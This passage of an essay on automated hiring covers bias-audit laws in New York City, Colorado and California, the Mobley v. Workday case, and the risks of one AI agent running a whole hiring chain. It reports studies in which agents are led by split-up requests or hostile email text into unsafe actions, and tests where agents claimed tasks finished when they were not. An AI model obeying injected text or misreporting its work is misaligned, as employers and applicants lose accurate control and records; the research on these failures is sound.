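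The available data may shrink as well. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report the race and sex of their workforce to the EEOC each year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in July to propose ending this requirement. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Former Democratic commissioners said the agency would lose a critical tool for finding patterns of discrimination. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they cannot show which step of a chain removed whom, but they can suggest where to look. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that both sides in a lawsuit can use such figures, and that some state laws may still require employers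 to collect them.

### New York City: the tool that outweighs everything else

States and cities have also written rules for automated tools. New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law covers tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

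The city's rules define the second phrase narrowly. It applies only if an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in some other way. A tool that accounts for 40% of a decision is covered if every other criterion counts for less, but not if an interview counts for 45%.

Under these rules, the parser in the invented example is almost certainly exempt because the city excludes tools that only convert or transcribe existing text, and so is the scheduling tool because it doesn't score anyone. The search is covered if it uses machine learning or similar methods to rank applicants, because its ranking is the only criterion for the 600 people nobody reads about. The credential check also works alone, but the law doesn't cover a simple comparison with a register of licences. A summary that recommends a candidate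 is covered only if the recommendation outweighs everything else the recruiter considers.

Sharma and Molamohammadi cite a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, who checked 391 employers and found that only 18 (5%) had published audit reports. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, used no such tools, or had decided that their tools fell below the threshold. Employers make that last judgement themselves and don't have to publish it.

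Publishing audits does not solve the problem either. Sharma and Molamohammadi also describe an analysis of 116 published audits that found missing demographic data and unclear methods. Some audits measured the demographic makeup of the people who advanced instead of how many qualified people in each group did not. The law places all its obligations on employers, and vendors can cite trade secrets to refuse to take part in an audit.

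The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls were misdirected. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

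A system that depends on complaints works badly for this kind of harm. An applicant whom the search leaves out will probably hear nothing or receive a polite rejection, and has no reason to suspect that they were ranked.

### Colorado and California: lower thresholds

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have applied to AI systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, helped make the decision, and was "capable of altering the outcome". This test is close to checking whether changing a tool's output would change who advances. Developers and employers would both have had duties. As Sharma and Molamohammadi describe, these would have included telling the state's attorney general within 90 days of discovering a discriminatory outcome.

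That version never took effect. Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026 after businesses complained that it was unworkable. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This includes influence that affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people, but not trivial influence. The threshold resembles the one in the AI Act and will probably lead to the same arguments about parsers.

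California has two sets of rules with very different thresholds. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has applied its job discrimination regulations to any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about employment. "Facilitates" sets a very low threshold. The regulations mention software that screens CVs for particular terms, so even a plain keyword search is covered. Under the regulations, online systems that screen out applicants because of their schedules may also discriminate on grounds such as religion or disability. A scheduling tool that offers only Saturday interviews could therefore create legal problems for an employer.

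An employer that uses a tool covered by these regulations can't defend a discriminatory result by saying that software produced it, and must keep the relevant records for four years, but coverage alone doesn't make the tool unlawful.

The other set, from California's privacy agency, requires businesses to give notice of certain automated decisions, explain them on request and in some cases let people opt out. Businesses that already automate such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology used to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

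This definition could cover the AI summaries, because the recruiter would have to do more than approve or reject what the software displays. The recruiter has the authority to invite anyone, but if they read only the summaries and not the CVs, the company might struggle to show that anyone analysed the other relevant information.

The table gives the most likely result for each tool in the invented chain.

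| Tool | New York City | Colorado, from 2027 | California, civil rights rules | California, privacy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | No | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| Credential check | Only if it uses machine learning or similar methods | Probably | Yes | Yes, if no one reviews failures |
| Database search | Yes, if it ranks with such methods | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI summaries | Only if they recommend or rate, and outweigh the rest | Probably | Yes | Only if the recruiter reads nothing else |
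| Scheduling tool | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely |

The search is covered nearly everywhere, as it probably would be under the AI Act. The parser removes 200 people, but New York's law doesn't cover it, and in two of the other columns its coverage is uncertain. A threshold based on how much weight a person gives a tool's output doesn't work well for a step that removes people before anyone considers its output.

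These tests also apply to one tool at a time, so five tools could each stay just under a threshold while together leaving the recruiter almost no choice. California's civil rights rules largely avoid this problem because their threshold is so low that a company would gain little by splitting a tool in two.

### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, rather than the employers that had rejected him. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment platform, and every one rejected him. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. He alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

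Workday replied, much as SCHUFA had, that its customers made the hiring decisions. It also argued that US discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and that a software supplier is none of these.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let the main part of the case proceed. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it didn't find jobs for people. But the law also covers an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role to Workday by having it screen applicants and reject some. By his account, Workday's software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying criteria that employers had set. The judge also reasoned that applicants could be left unprotected if vendors were never liable, because an employer might hand its screening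 to a company they couldn't sue, and might not itself have intended or even known about the discrimination.

The ruling concerned Mobley's allegations, which he still has to prove. Its reasoning would probably apply to the vendor of the invented company's search if the search uses its own ranking to choose the 100 people the recruiter sees. It would be much harder to apply to the parser, which resembles ordinary office software, or to a credential check that enforces a requirement the company wrote. So a vendor might avoid liability as an agent by selling only the steps that look clerical, even if those steps remove hundreds of people.

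In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. It covers applicants aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom its tools did not recommend. Workday objected that the applicants had different qualifications and had sought different jobs at different companies, and said that its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. Judge Lin held that a large number of possible victims was no reason to refuse. If the allegations were true, the applicants had all had to compete on unequal terms, whether or not they would have got the job.

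That is essentially the injury the Supreme Court recognised in *Teal*. Defining the injury this way also means applicants don't have to show how they would have fared in the rest of each employer's chain. But the certification is preliminary, and Workday can ask the judge to break up the collective once both sides have gathered evidence. That request might succeed if employers configured the tools very differently. In July 2025 the judge extended the collective to people screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought the year before, and ordered the company to identify customers that had switched on its AI features.

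Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had accepted that argument, but Judge Lin rejected it in March 2026. The Justice Department's opinion three months later didn't undermine her ruling, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age discrimination from it. The argument that liability pushes employers towards unconstitutional decisions is much weaker for age than for race, because the Constitution restricts classification by age far less strictly.

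None of these rulings settled whether Workday's tools put older applicants at a disadvantage. To find out, the two sides will need records of who applied to each employer, how the software rated them and what happened next. Researchers have rarely obtained records of this kind.

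## What changes when one AI agent carries out the whole chain?

The records in the Workday case should at least show which tools each employer used and what they did with each applicant. An employer that hands its hiring to an *AI agent* may struggle to reconstruct even that. An AI agent pursues a goal through many actions and chooses each one itself as it goes, so nobody can list the steps until it has finished.

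### One action at a time

A person sets a goal, and the agent drafts a plan. The agent then takes an action, such as opening a file, and uses the result to choose the next action. It repeats this loop until it judges that it has reached the goal or hits a limit on time or cost.

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into three parts. The model proposes actions. The environment consists of the files, databases and inboxes that the actions can change. A control layer between them, called the harness, checks each proposed action, carries it out if the rules allow it, and returns the result to the model. A model that is safe in one harness can therefore be dangerous in another.

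Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, argue that limits on an agent belong in this control layer and not in the model's instructions. An agent that summarises emails should have a connection that can read the inbox but can't send or delete anything. Telling the model not to delete emails is unreliable, because hostile text in an email might cause it to delete them anyway. They also recommend authorising each use of a tool separately.

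These are sensible precautions against an agent that wipes a database, but they do little to prevent an unfair selection. The harness can check whether the agent is allowed to open a CV or send an invitation, but in hiring both will nearly always be allowed. Nothing prompts it to check whether the agent is allowed to drop 600 applicants, because the agent can do that without taking any action, by never opening their CVs or never mentioning them again.

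A person could instead approve every action, but this could take almost as long as reading every CV. If the agent takes five actions for each of 1,000 applicants and each approval takes ten seconds, the approvals will take about 14 hours. Spending a minute reading each CV would take about 17 hours. Most employers will presumably approve whole types of action in advance.

Checking each action separately can also miss harmful work that people have divided into requests that each look innocent. Bisconti and colleagues built their benchmark to measure whether office agents can be led into making unsafe changes to files over a series of requests. Across nine models, the attempts succeeded in 44.4% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the easiest to lead astray, at 92.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the hardest, at 20.5%.

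### The invented chain as a single instruction

Suppose the invented company replaces its five tools with an agent. It gives the agent access to the applications, the licence register, the manager's calendar and an email account, and tells it to find the best candidates for the five jobs and book 30 interviews. The manager still chooses whom to hire.

Some applicants would be better off. The agent can compare the text it extracted with the original CV, notice that two columns have run together, and read the page again. It can recognise that someone who "ran salaries for 200 staff" has done payroll. It could also read all 1,000 CVs, whereas the recruiter had time to read only 100 summaries.

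But the agent might not read every CV. Suppose one applicant in ten meets its standard. If it reads CVs in the order they arrived and stops once it has 40 strong candidates, it will stop after about 400. The other 600 will go unread, the same number that the database search eliminated. This favours people who applied early, although no one at the company chose to favour them.

Using one agent also removes the handovers between tools, where applicants were easiest to count. In the original chain, each tool passed a list to the next, so an auditor could compare the numbers of men and women on successive lists. The agent may take three actions on one applicant and twelve on another, and may gradually lower its assessment of someone without ever marking them as rejected. The product rule still holds for any stages an auditor can define, but the agent's work may have no natural stages.

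In return, the company gets one operator to question and possibly one log of everything the agent opened, searched for and wrote. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a record can reveal. The researchers simulated hiring committees in which three language-model agents screened each candidate and three more, playing executives, considered those who passed. They based the CVs on real ones and varied details such as names, ages, universities, hobbies and career gaps while keeping experience and skills fixed.

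Across about 311,000 recorded cases, career gaps made little difference to who got hired. But in their private notes, the agents treated candidates with gaps more suspiciously and asked for more sceptical checks on them. The researchers then gave the agents new rules, such as requiring them to have job-related evidence before calling a gap a risk. The combined measure of unequal treatment fell by 72.3%, while the overall hiring rate changed by only 1.86 percentage points.

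The researchers devised that measure themselves, and it relies partly on keyword matching. Nobody carried out the checks the agents asked for, so the extra suspicion could not have uncovered anything. The agents also wrote the notes at the researchers' request, and a model's stated reasons aren't always the ones that produced its answer. A log is more reliable evidence of what an agent opened and sent than of why it did so.

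Agents that do much of this work are already in use. According to Nannini and colleagues, recruitment agents typically screen CVs, rank candidates, question them by chat, book interviews and draft emails telling them whether they have progressed. These agents connect to employers' application-tracking software, such as Workday and Greenhouse. Outsiders know little about how carefully developers test agents in general. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 products of all kinds cited by Nannini and colleagues, fewer than 20% of developers disclosed a formal safety policy and fewer than 10% reported an outside safety evaluation.

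### Errors that accumulate

An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of completing 50 actions without an error, so nearly four runs in ten will contain at least one mistake.

This calculation holds even if errors are not independent, as long as the agent has a 99% chance of getting each action right when it has made no mistake so far. Those probabilities multiply in the same way as selection rates in a chain. If one mistake leads to others, the flawed runs get worse, but the share of flawless runs stays the same. An agent that misreads the licence requirement at the start could perform the next 49 actions perfectly and still choose the wrong people.

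The weaker condition also fails when some applicants' CVs are harder to process than others. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 90% of CVs but makes errors in 10% of its actions on the rest, which have awkward layouts. Its average error rate is still 1%. After 50 actions on each CV, 90% of applicants have a flawless record, compared with 61% if the error rate were 1% for everyone. But nearly all of the other 10% have at least one error, and they average five. If awkward layouts are more common in one group, its members are more likely to be harmed.

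Agents can also correct their own errors, which a fixed chain of tools generally can't. An agent that catches and fixes half its errors in time would have a 78% chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors, and one that catches nine in ten would have a 95% chance. How many it catches depends on whether wrong results look wrong. A failed login is obvious, but a CV with a missing paragraph can look complete. Nannini and colleagues cite tests of deployed agents in which some reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't.

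Nor do all errors matter equally. Most of the agent's actions concern one applicant, but interpreting the job description affects all 1,000.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a real case of mistakes building up. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and managed stock competently, but over a month it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to people who asked. Months later, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices with improved models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation.

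This agent's performance depended heavily on who was dealing with it, so no single error rate describes it. Job applicants also have a reason to influence the agent that judges them. A shop owner can see bad decisions in the accounts within weeks, but an employer has no comparable figure for the good candidates it missed.

### Harmless facts that become sensitive together

An agent with access to the whole chain can combine facts that separate tools would have kept apart. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) studied this problem in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, using groups of agents that each held one table of data, harmless on its own. One table matched customer numbers to names, another listed what each customer had bought, and a third contained insurance claims. Someone who questioned all three agents could work out that John had no diagnosed heart condition but had bought a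 blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he was probably worried about his heart.

The researchers built 119 scenarios, some leading to sensitive conclusions and others to harmless ones, and had one AI agent question the others, which held the data. They compared several ways for those agents to decide whether to answer.

| How the agents decide | Sensitive requests blocked | Harmless tasks that still succeed |
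|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step about the request | 31–39% with two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Also infer what the questioner is trying to learn | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Share their records and vote, with one objection enough to refuse | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The leaks are probably worse in this study than they would be in practice, because the researchers gave the questioner a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask them. The data were also artificial. But the trade-off in the table is likely to persist, since agents are useful largely because they combine facts from different places.

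Suppose a job applicant asks for a morning interview, needs a room without stairs, and has an eight-month gap in her CV. Each fact is ordinary, but together they suggest an illness. In the original chain, the scheduling tool received her two requests, and only the earlier tools had her CV. The single agent has all three facts when it decides whom to invite.

This can happen without a hostile questioner. The defences in the table don't help, because they rely on separate agents that can refuse to share data, and here one agent holds all of it. As a safeguard, the company could bring back a handover by letting a second agent, with access only to the calendar, book interviews after the selection is final. Patil and colleagues didn't test a single agent with all the data, so it is unclear how often one would draw such a conclusion or act on it.

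### Bias passed from one model to the next

Some systems divide the work among several agents that read each other's output. A company might hope that agents with different roles would catch one another's biases, as a panel of interviewers is supposed to.

Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, tested this hope with 70 scenarios, such as visa applications and organ transplants. Each scenario offered a choice between three people who differed in age, gender and race. Every agent gave a probability to each person and passed its reasoning to the next agent. The researchers scored how unequal the probabilities were. The score is 0 when all three are equal and rises by half when a split of 60/20/20 becomes 70/20/10.

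The score generally grew as agents built on earlier reasoning. In one arrangement with several agents in each round, the score by the fourth round was 2.04 times the first agent's for GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times for DeepSeek-R1, and 1.44 times for a mixture of the two models. The score still grew when the agents were made to act as a doctor, a lawyer, an engineer and a merchant.

A higher score shows that agents became more certain, not necessarily more prejudiced. The prompts also told them to consider age, race and gender, which no sensible employer would do, and most of the models were old by the time the study appeared. The study's more useful finding for hiring is that later agents treated an earlier agent's weak reason as evidence. Their judgments weren't independent, so agreement among four agents may be worth little more than one agent's opinion. A single agent that rereads its own notes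 could plausibly treat its earlier weak reasons as evidence too.

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, used newer models in a system that predicted whether students would pass mathematics. One agent described patterns in the data, another made a prediction, and a judge settled disagreements between that prediction and a conventional statistical model's. The researchers introduced the bias themselves by secretly telling one or more agents to favour female students in borderline cases. They measured the effect by adding the fall in women's predicted failure rate to the rise in men's.

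Wu and colleagues conclude that biased agents together can produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Their results support this for only two of the five models.

| Model | Sum of the effects when each agent alone is biased | Effect when all three are biased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 points | 9.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 points | 36.6 points |
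| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 points | 14.3 points |

The excess for GPT-5.4 is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, so Gemini 3 is the only clear case. The bias of a whole chain can exceed the combined bias of its steps in some systems, but these results don't show that it generally does.

Results were more encouraging in the system that included the judge and the statistical model, which was not given the biased instructions. There, a biased prediction agent had, on average, a 74% smaller effect than in a simpler system without them. This protection was weaker when the judge was also biased. An independent check seems to help more than another agent that reads the same notes.

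Two more simulations found that bias spreads. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025) reports that communication between agents could amplify stereotypes more than threefold, the top of its range. Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, found that a small minority of agents with fixed, extreme opinions shifted the others' opinions. Neither result comes from hiring, and an employer's agents would normally exchange facts about candidates as well as opinions.

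### Does a general-purpose agent have an intended purpose?

The EU AI Act doesn't define "agent", but its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's classification depends on its use, not on how it is built. An agent that screens CVs, ranks candidates or schedules interviews according to applicants' attributes is high-risk, whatever its maker calls it, but the same software is not high-risk when used to summarise meeting notes.

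On this view, the invented company's agent is clearly doing high-risk work. The company would also lose the separate exemptions that the parser and the scheduling tool might have had.

Under the Act, a system's risk class depends on the *intended purpose* its provider gives it, but a general-purpose agent gets its purpose from whoever types the instruction. Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a provider can avoid the high-risk class by how it describes the agent, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use it. They welcome the Commission's draft guidelines, under which a provider has to exclude high-risk uses consistently in everything it publishes. If the draft is adopted, the company's position will depend on what the agent's provider has said about hiring.

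| What the maker says | Probable provider of the high-risk system | Help the employer can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the agent for recruitment | The maker | The instructions and information that high-risk providers owe their customers |
| Offers it for almost any task and doesn't exclude hiring | The maker | The same |
| Clearly excludes hiring | The employer, if it uses the agent for hiring anyway | Possibly none |

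The bottom row follows from the exception in Article 25 that could also leave an employer without its parser vendor's help.

Nannini and colleagues describe a dilemma for companies that sell general agents. Such a company can restrict its agent's uses through contracts and technical limits, or design the agent for the most demanding foreseeable use. Most will probably prefer the restriction, since adding a contract clause costs far less than meeting the full set of high-risk obligations. Enforcing the restriction technically is harder, because an agent that refused to open CVs would stop employers from using it to rank applicants but would also stop a job-seeker from getting help with her own.

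The developer of the underlying model may be yet another company. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model developers usually have the most expertise, while the companies that build or use agents know the most about the setting where the agent works. The Act requires comparatively little of those who use high-risk systems, although an employer decides which tools and files its agent can access.

### Can anyone classify an agent before selling it?

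Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach suits products with clear boundaries and stable risks. An agent's risks change when someone gives it new access. If the invented company connects its stationery-ordering agent to the applicant database, the agent becomes far more consequential, even though its maker has changed nothing.

The duties that follow from classifying a system as high-risk are also hard to apply to such an agent. Providers must state how accurate the system is, but there is no agreed list of the best 30 people out of 1,000 to compare with the agent's choice. They must manage risks, but only those they can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers information. People must be able to stop the system, but stopping an agent after it has sent 700 rejections doesn't recall them. Some users must assess how the system will affect people's rights before they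 start using it, but this duty generally doesn't apply to private employers.

Several of these objections also apply to older hiring software. For example, no one has a correct list of the best candidates to test a ranking algorithm against. The stronger objection is that an agent can change how it works after it is sold.

Nannini and colleagues offer a way to decide when an agent's behaviour calls for a new assessment. If a provider foresaw, tested and documented that an agent would choose among certain tools, that choice is part of the product and needs no new assessment. If the agent keeps training on data from its users, it may become a substantially modified system, which does need one. The hardest case is unplanned drift. For example, an agent that keeps notes from one vacancy to the next might record that the manager hired three people from the same firm, and begin to favour that firm's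 staff.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet the Act's requirements if its provider can't trace such drift. They present this as existing law, but the EU has since postponed the rules for recruitment systems until December 2027.

Classification before sale can therefore work reasonably well for an agent that its maker sells for recruitment, with a fixed set of tools and no memory between vacancies. For a general agent, the maker can classify only what it has promised, and the employer's choices determine the rest. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that regulators pay more attention to the tools, permissions and surroundings that shape an agent's behaviour. They also mention recent laws in California and New York that place duties on large developers instead of on particular systems, but such laws would not cover a recruiting agent from a small company.

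### The case that an agent is easier to regulate

Replacing the chain with one agent would arguably make a regulator's job simpler. When four vendors each sell a harmless-looking tool, they can all truthfully say that they don't select anyone. But a company that tells one agent to find the best candidates has put in writing that the agent selects people. The regulator wouldn't need the Commission's rule on combined systems or have to decide whether the parser is separable from the search.

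Testing could also be simpler. To find out how four vendors' tools interact, an auditor needs access to all of them and a way to pass the same applicants through in order. With an agent, the auditor can submit 1,000 invented applications, change the names or layouts, and compare which 30 people it invites each time. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that some faults may be fixable with better instructions, without replacing a product.

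The argument is convincing about classification but less so about testing, because the result of one run may not predict the result of the next. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, compared two ways of screening invented CVs. In one, a language model judged each application in a single call. In the other, the employer's agent questioned the applicant's agent before deciding. They repeated both on 191 borderline applications and adjusted the single call's pass mark so that both methods passed similar numbers.

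With GPT-5.5, the two-agent method was less consistent than the single call. Of the applications that passed in at least one of two runs, it passed 66% to 71% in both, compared with 74% to 87% for the single call. Only 35% to 43% of the applications that passed under either method passed under both. An employer that switched methods could therefore pass the same number of borderline applicants but replace 40% to 48% of them. The study can't show which method chooses better, and clear-cut applications would vary much less. But an auditor would need to run an agent many times to separate the effect of an applicant's name from ordinary variation.

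Even with one agent, responsibility may be split among several companies. The agent may call a search tool from one vendor and a background check from another, which recreates much of the old chain.

Finally, an employer can split the job into separate requests. A recruiter could ask the agent on Monday to put the CVs in a table, on Tuesday to list everyone who mentions payroll, and on Wednesday to summarise the first 100. Each request sounds clerical, and the recruiter may not intend to avoid any rule. An authority could recognise a selection process if it saw all three requests, but not if it saw only the maker's description of a general office assistant.

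## Who could review the whole chain, and how?

Usually nobody sees that recruiter's three requests together, and usually nobody sees separate tools together either. Each tool has an owner, so *step-by-step review*, which assesses each tool or task separately, happens more or less by default. *Whole-chain review*, which assesses how all the steps together affect the final outcome, needs someone who can follow applicants from the first step to the last.

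### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any official responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. Thompson argued that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone, both distort the idea of responsibility.

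One excuse that Thompson (2017) examines in *Designing Responsibility* is that someone else would have done the same thing. If that excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. Another is ignorance, which Thompson rejects when that kind of mistake was likely, even if nobody could have predicted the particular one. The invented company could have known that parsers garble some CVs, even though it could not have predicted whose.

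Even so, Thompson thinks blaming individuals cannot always account for all of the harm, because the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's faults. He proposes naming, in advance, people who must monitor how an organisation's parts fit together and make or recommend changes. These overseers need to be independent and well informed, but the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends in it. At the invented company, the head of recruitment knows the chain best but probably bought the tools.

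Sharma and Molamohammadi describe this problem in hiring, where vendors design the tools but can't see how they perform in use, while employers choose and configure them but can't inspect the algorithms. In their fictional case, an employer licenses a screening platform, and eighteen months later the vendor buys the company that developed the platform's matching model. The version in use no longer matches the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that some groups of candidates are disappearing, the vendor blames the employer's thresholds and the employer blames the model. Nobody can establish whether the problem began before the takeover. The employer has a legal duty to fix it but can't alter the model, and the vendor can't alter the employer's settings.

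An employer can count who enters and leaves each step without reading any vendor's code, and it needs the vendors mainly to find out why people leave. So Sharma and Molamohammadi seem to overstate the problem when they add that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated.

The engineers who build the parts may not regard the whole as their concern. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers about modular software, which is divided into self-contained parts so that programmers can work on one without knowing how the others work inside. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought someone else in the chain should deal with it. One compared his work to making a machine that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations,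 left any bias for the client to deal with when running the final service.

Knowing how a customer would use the software could change this. One engineer watched footage for a project the client called "object tracking" and saw garment workers on fifteen-hour shifts. She realised that the system would report their breaks, and her team delayed the work until the client withdrew. The interviews show how some engineers reason, but not how common that reasoning is. None of the engineers quoted built hiring tools, though a parser's developer is similarly far from the applicant who never hears back.

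### What a reviewer would need

Six methods could each show part of what a chain does.

| Method | What it requires | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Map of every exit | Settings, manuals and interviews with staff | The employer and the vendors |
| Selection rates | One identifier for each applicant across all tools, and group membership | The employer and the database vendor, if applicants state their group |
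| Matched applications | Invented CVs and a test copy of each tool | The tester writes the CVs, but vendors control the copies |
| Random advancement | A random sample of rejected applicants, and their later results | The employer |
| Hazard analysis | An account of how people and tools instruct and inform each other | The employer and the vendors, partly in no written form |
| Record of an agent's run | Every instruction, file opened, search and message | The agent's maker, the employer and the owners of any tools it calls |

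### Mapping the exits

As an easy first step, a reviewer can list every point where an application can stop or wait. For each point, the reviewer should note what triggers the stop or delay, who chose the setting, whether the applicant hears about it, and whether anyone can reverse it.

In the invented chain, the parser's manual would probably not mention rejection. The map would show that an applicant who doesn't return a corrected form is dropped, and that one who returns it late may miss the search. It would also show that the credential check rejects people automatically, that the search displays 100 names, and that the scheduling tool offers only certain times. The company could change these last three settings, and may never have discussed them.

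A map doesn't show how many people each exit affects or which groups they belong to. It can also place an exit at the wrong step. If the parser loses the paragraph about payroll, the applicant drops out at the search step even though the error occurred during parsing, so the map should record what information each step passes to the next. The map goes out of date whenever a vendor updates a tool.

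### Counting from start to finish

One round of hiring exposed the gaps at the parser and the credential check in the invented chain, but detecting a gap in the final hires would take many more rounds. Suppose the true impact ratio over the whole chain is 0.8. With the same mix of applicants, the company would need about 340 hires, or 68 rounds of this size, to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant gap. It would need only about eight rounds if it counted invitations instead of hires. It could combine rounds for the same job, but combining different jobs would risk hiding gaps, as it did at pymetrics.

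These comparisons are useful only if the company knows which tools and settings it was using each time. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend logging the version of each tool behind every decision, along with the thresholds and any manual overrides, because vendors may not keep old versions. If women's selection rate at the search stage fell in June, a company with such a log could check whether the vendor had updated the search tool in May.

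Selection rates miss most of what the summaries do, and they can't show whether the people who left were qualified.

### Sending matched applications through

A tester can find out whether a detail matters by submitting two applications that differ only in that detail. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Language models wrote CVs with no personal identity, some suited to a job and some not. They then wrote nine more versions of each, adding different combinations of sex, origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability. A ranking model ordered 100 candidates for each of five jobs.

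Of 90 checks, 86 passed, four gave warnings that needed investigation, and none failed. Changing the candidates' identities changed between 8% and 16% of the people in the top ten. Making every candidate an older woman with a disability moved candidates the most, by an average of about five places. Three of the four warnings concerned the quality of the ranking, and one of those arose with the neutral CVs, so it had nothing to do with bias.

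In a single run, the study tested a model that resembles the ranking part of an applicant tracking system, not the complete system its title suggests. Nearly all of the team work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Yashwant and colleagues say that anyone who wants to rely on such results externally should repeat the trials first.

A more serious weakness of the design is that each version competed only against CVs with the same identity. If the software deducted the same amount from every older woman's score, their order among themselves would not change, and the software would pass every check based on rank. Only a comparison of raw scores could reveal the penalty. Yashwant and colleagues did compare them, and the average change never exceeded 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in a real pool older women compete with young men, and a small penalty can make someone lose a place. A better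 test would change one CV at a time and leave the rest of the pool unchanged.

Their use of unsuited candidates is worth copying, because software could pass a test made up only of good CVs by raising the score of everyone from a particular group, including people who couldn't do the job.

In the invented chain, a tester could submit the same CVs in one-column and two-column layouts and count how many of each version reach the recruiter's list of 100. This would show the parser's effect on the search, which neither vendor can see alone. The tester would need a copy of the system, because invented applicants would otherwise take places from real ones. The credential check would also need a test mode that accepts invented licences. Replaying real applicants' data, as pymetrics did, avoids artificial CVs but still depends on the vendor. Neither approach covers the interviews, since an invented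 applicant can't attend one.

### Letting some rejected applicants through

To find out how rejected applicants would have done, a company could choose a few of them at random and let them continue, without telling the recruiter or the manager which ones they are.

Suppose the invented company reserves four of its 40 invitations in each round for people from the 600 whom the search left out. After 25 rounds, it will have interviewed 100 of them, if everyone attends. If the manager considers five of them good enough to hire, the company can estimate that the search leaves out 30 such people each round. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10 to 70, but even 10 would be worth knowing about when the company has only five vacancies.

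Reading a sample of rejected CVs costs less, but this method tests the applicants themselves. It would also begin to show how often qualified people in each group fail each test, which the corrections by Blum and colleagues assume a company already knows. Measuring those rates would take much longer, because only about 35 of the 100 would be women.

In each round, four people lose interviews they would otherwise have had. The company also has to exclude anyone it can't lawfully employ, such as the surgeon without a licence. The method uses the manager's judgement as the standard, so if the manager and the search undervalue the same people, the search will look accurate.

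An employer could go further by hiring some of the people its tests reject. The US Army Air Forces ran a similar experiment during the Second World War, sending more than 1,000 men to pilot training whatever their scores on its aptitude tests, though few companies could afford to do the same.

### Looking for dangerous interactions

Engineers have long known that a system can cause an accident even though every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed a method called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to find such cases in advance. It has four stages, and each of them can be applied to hiring:

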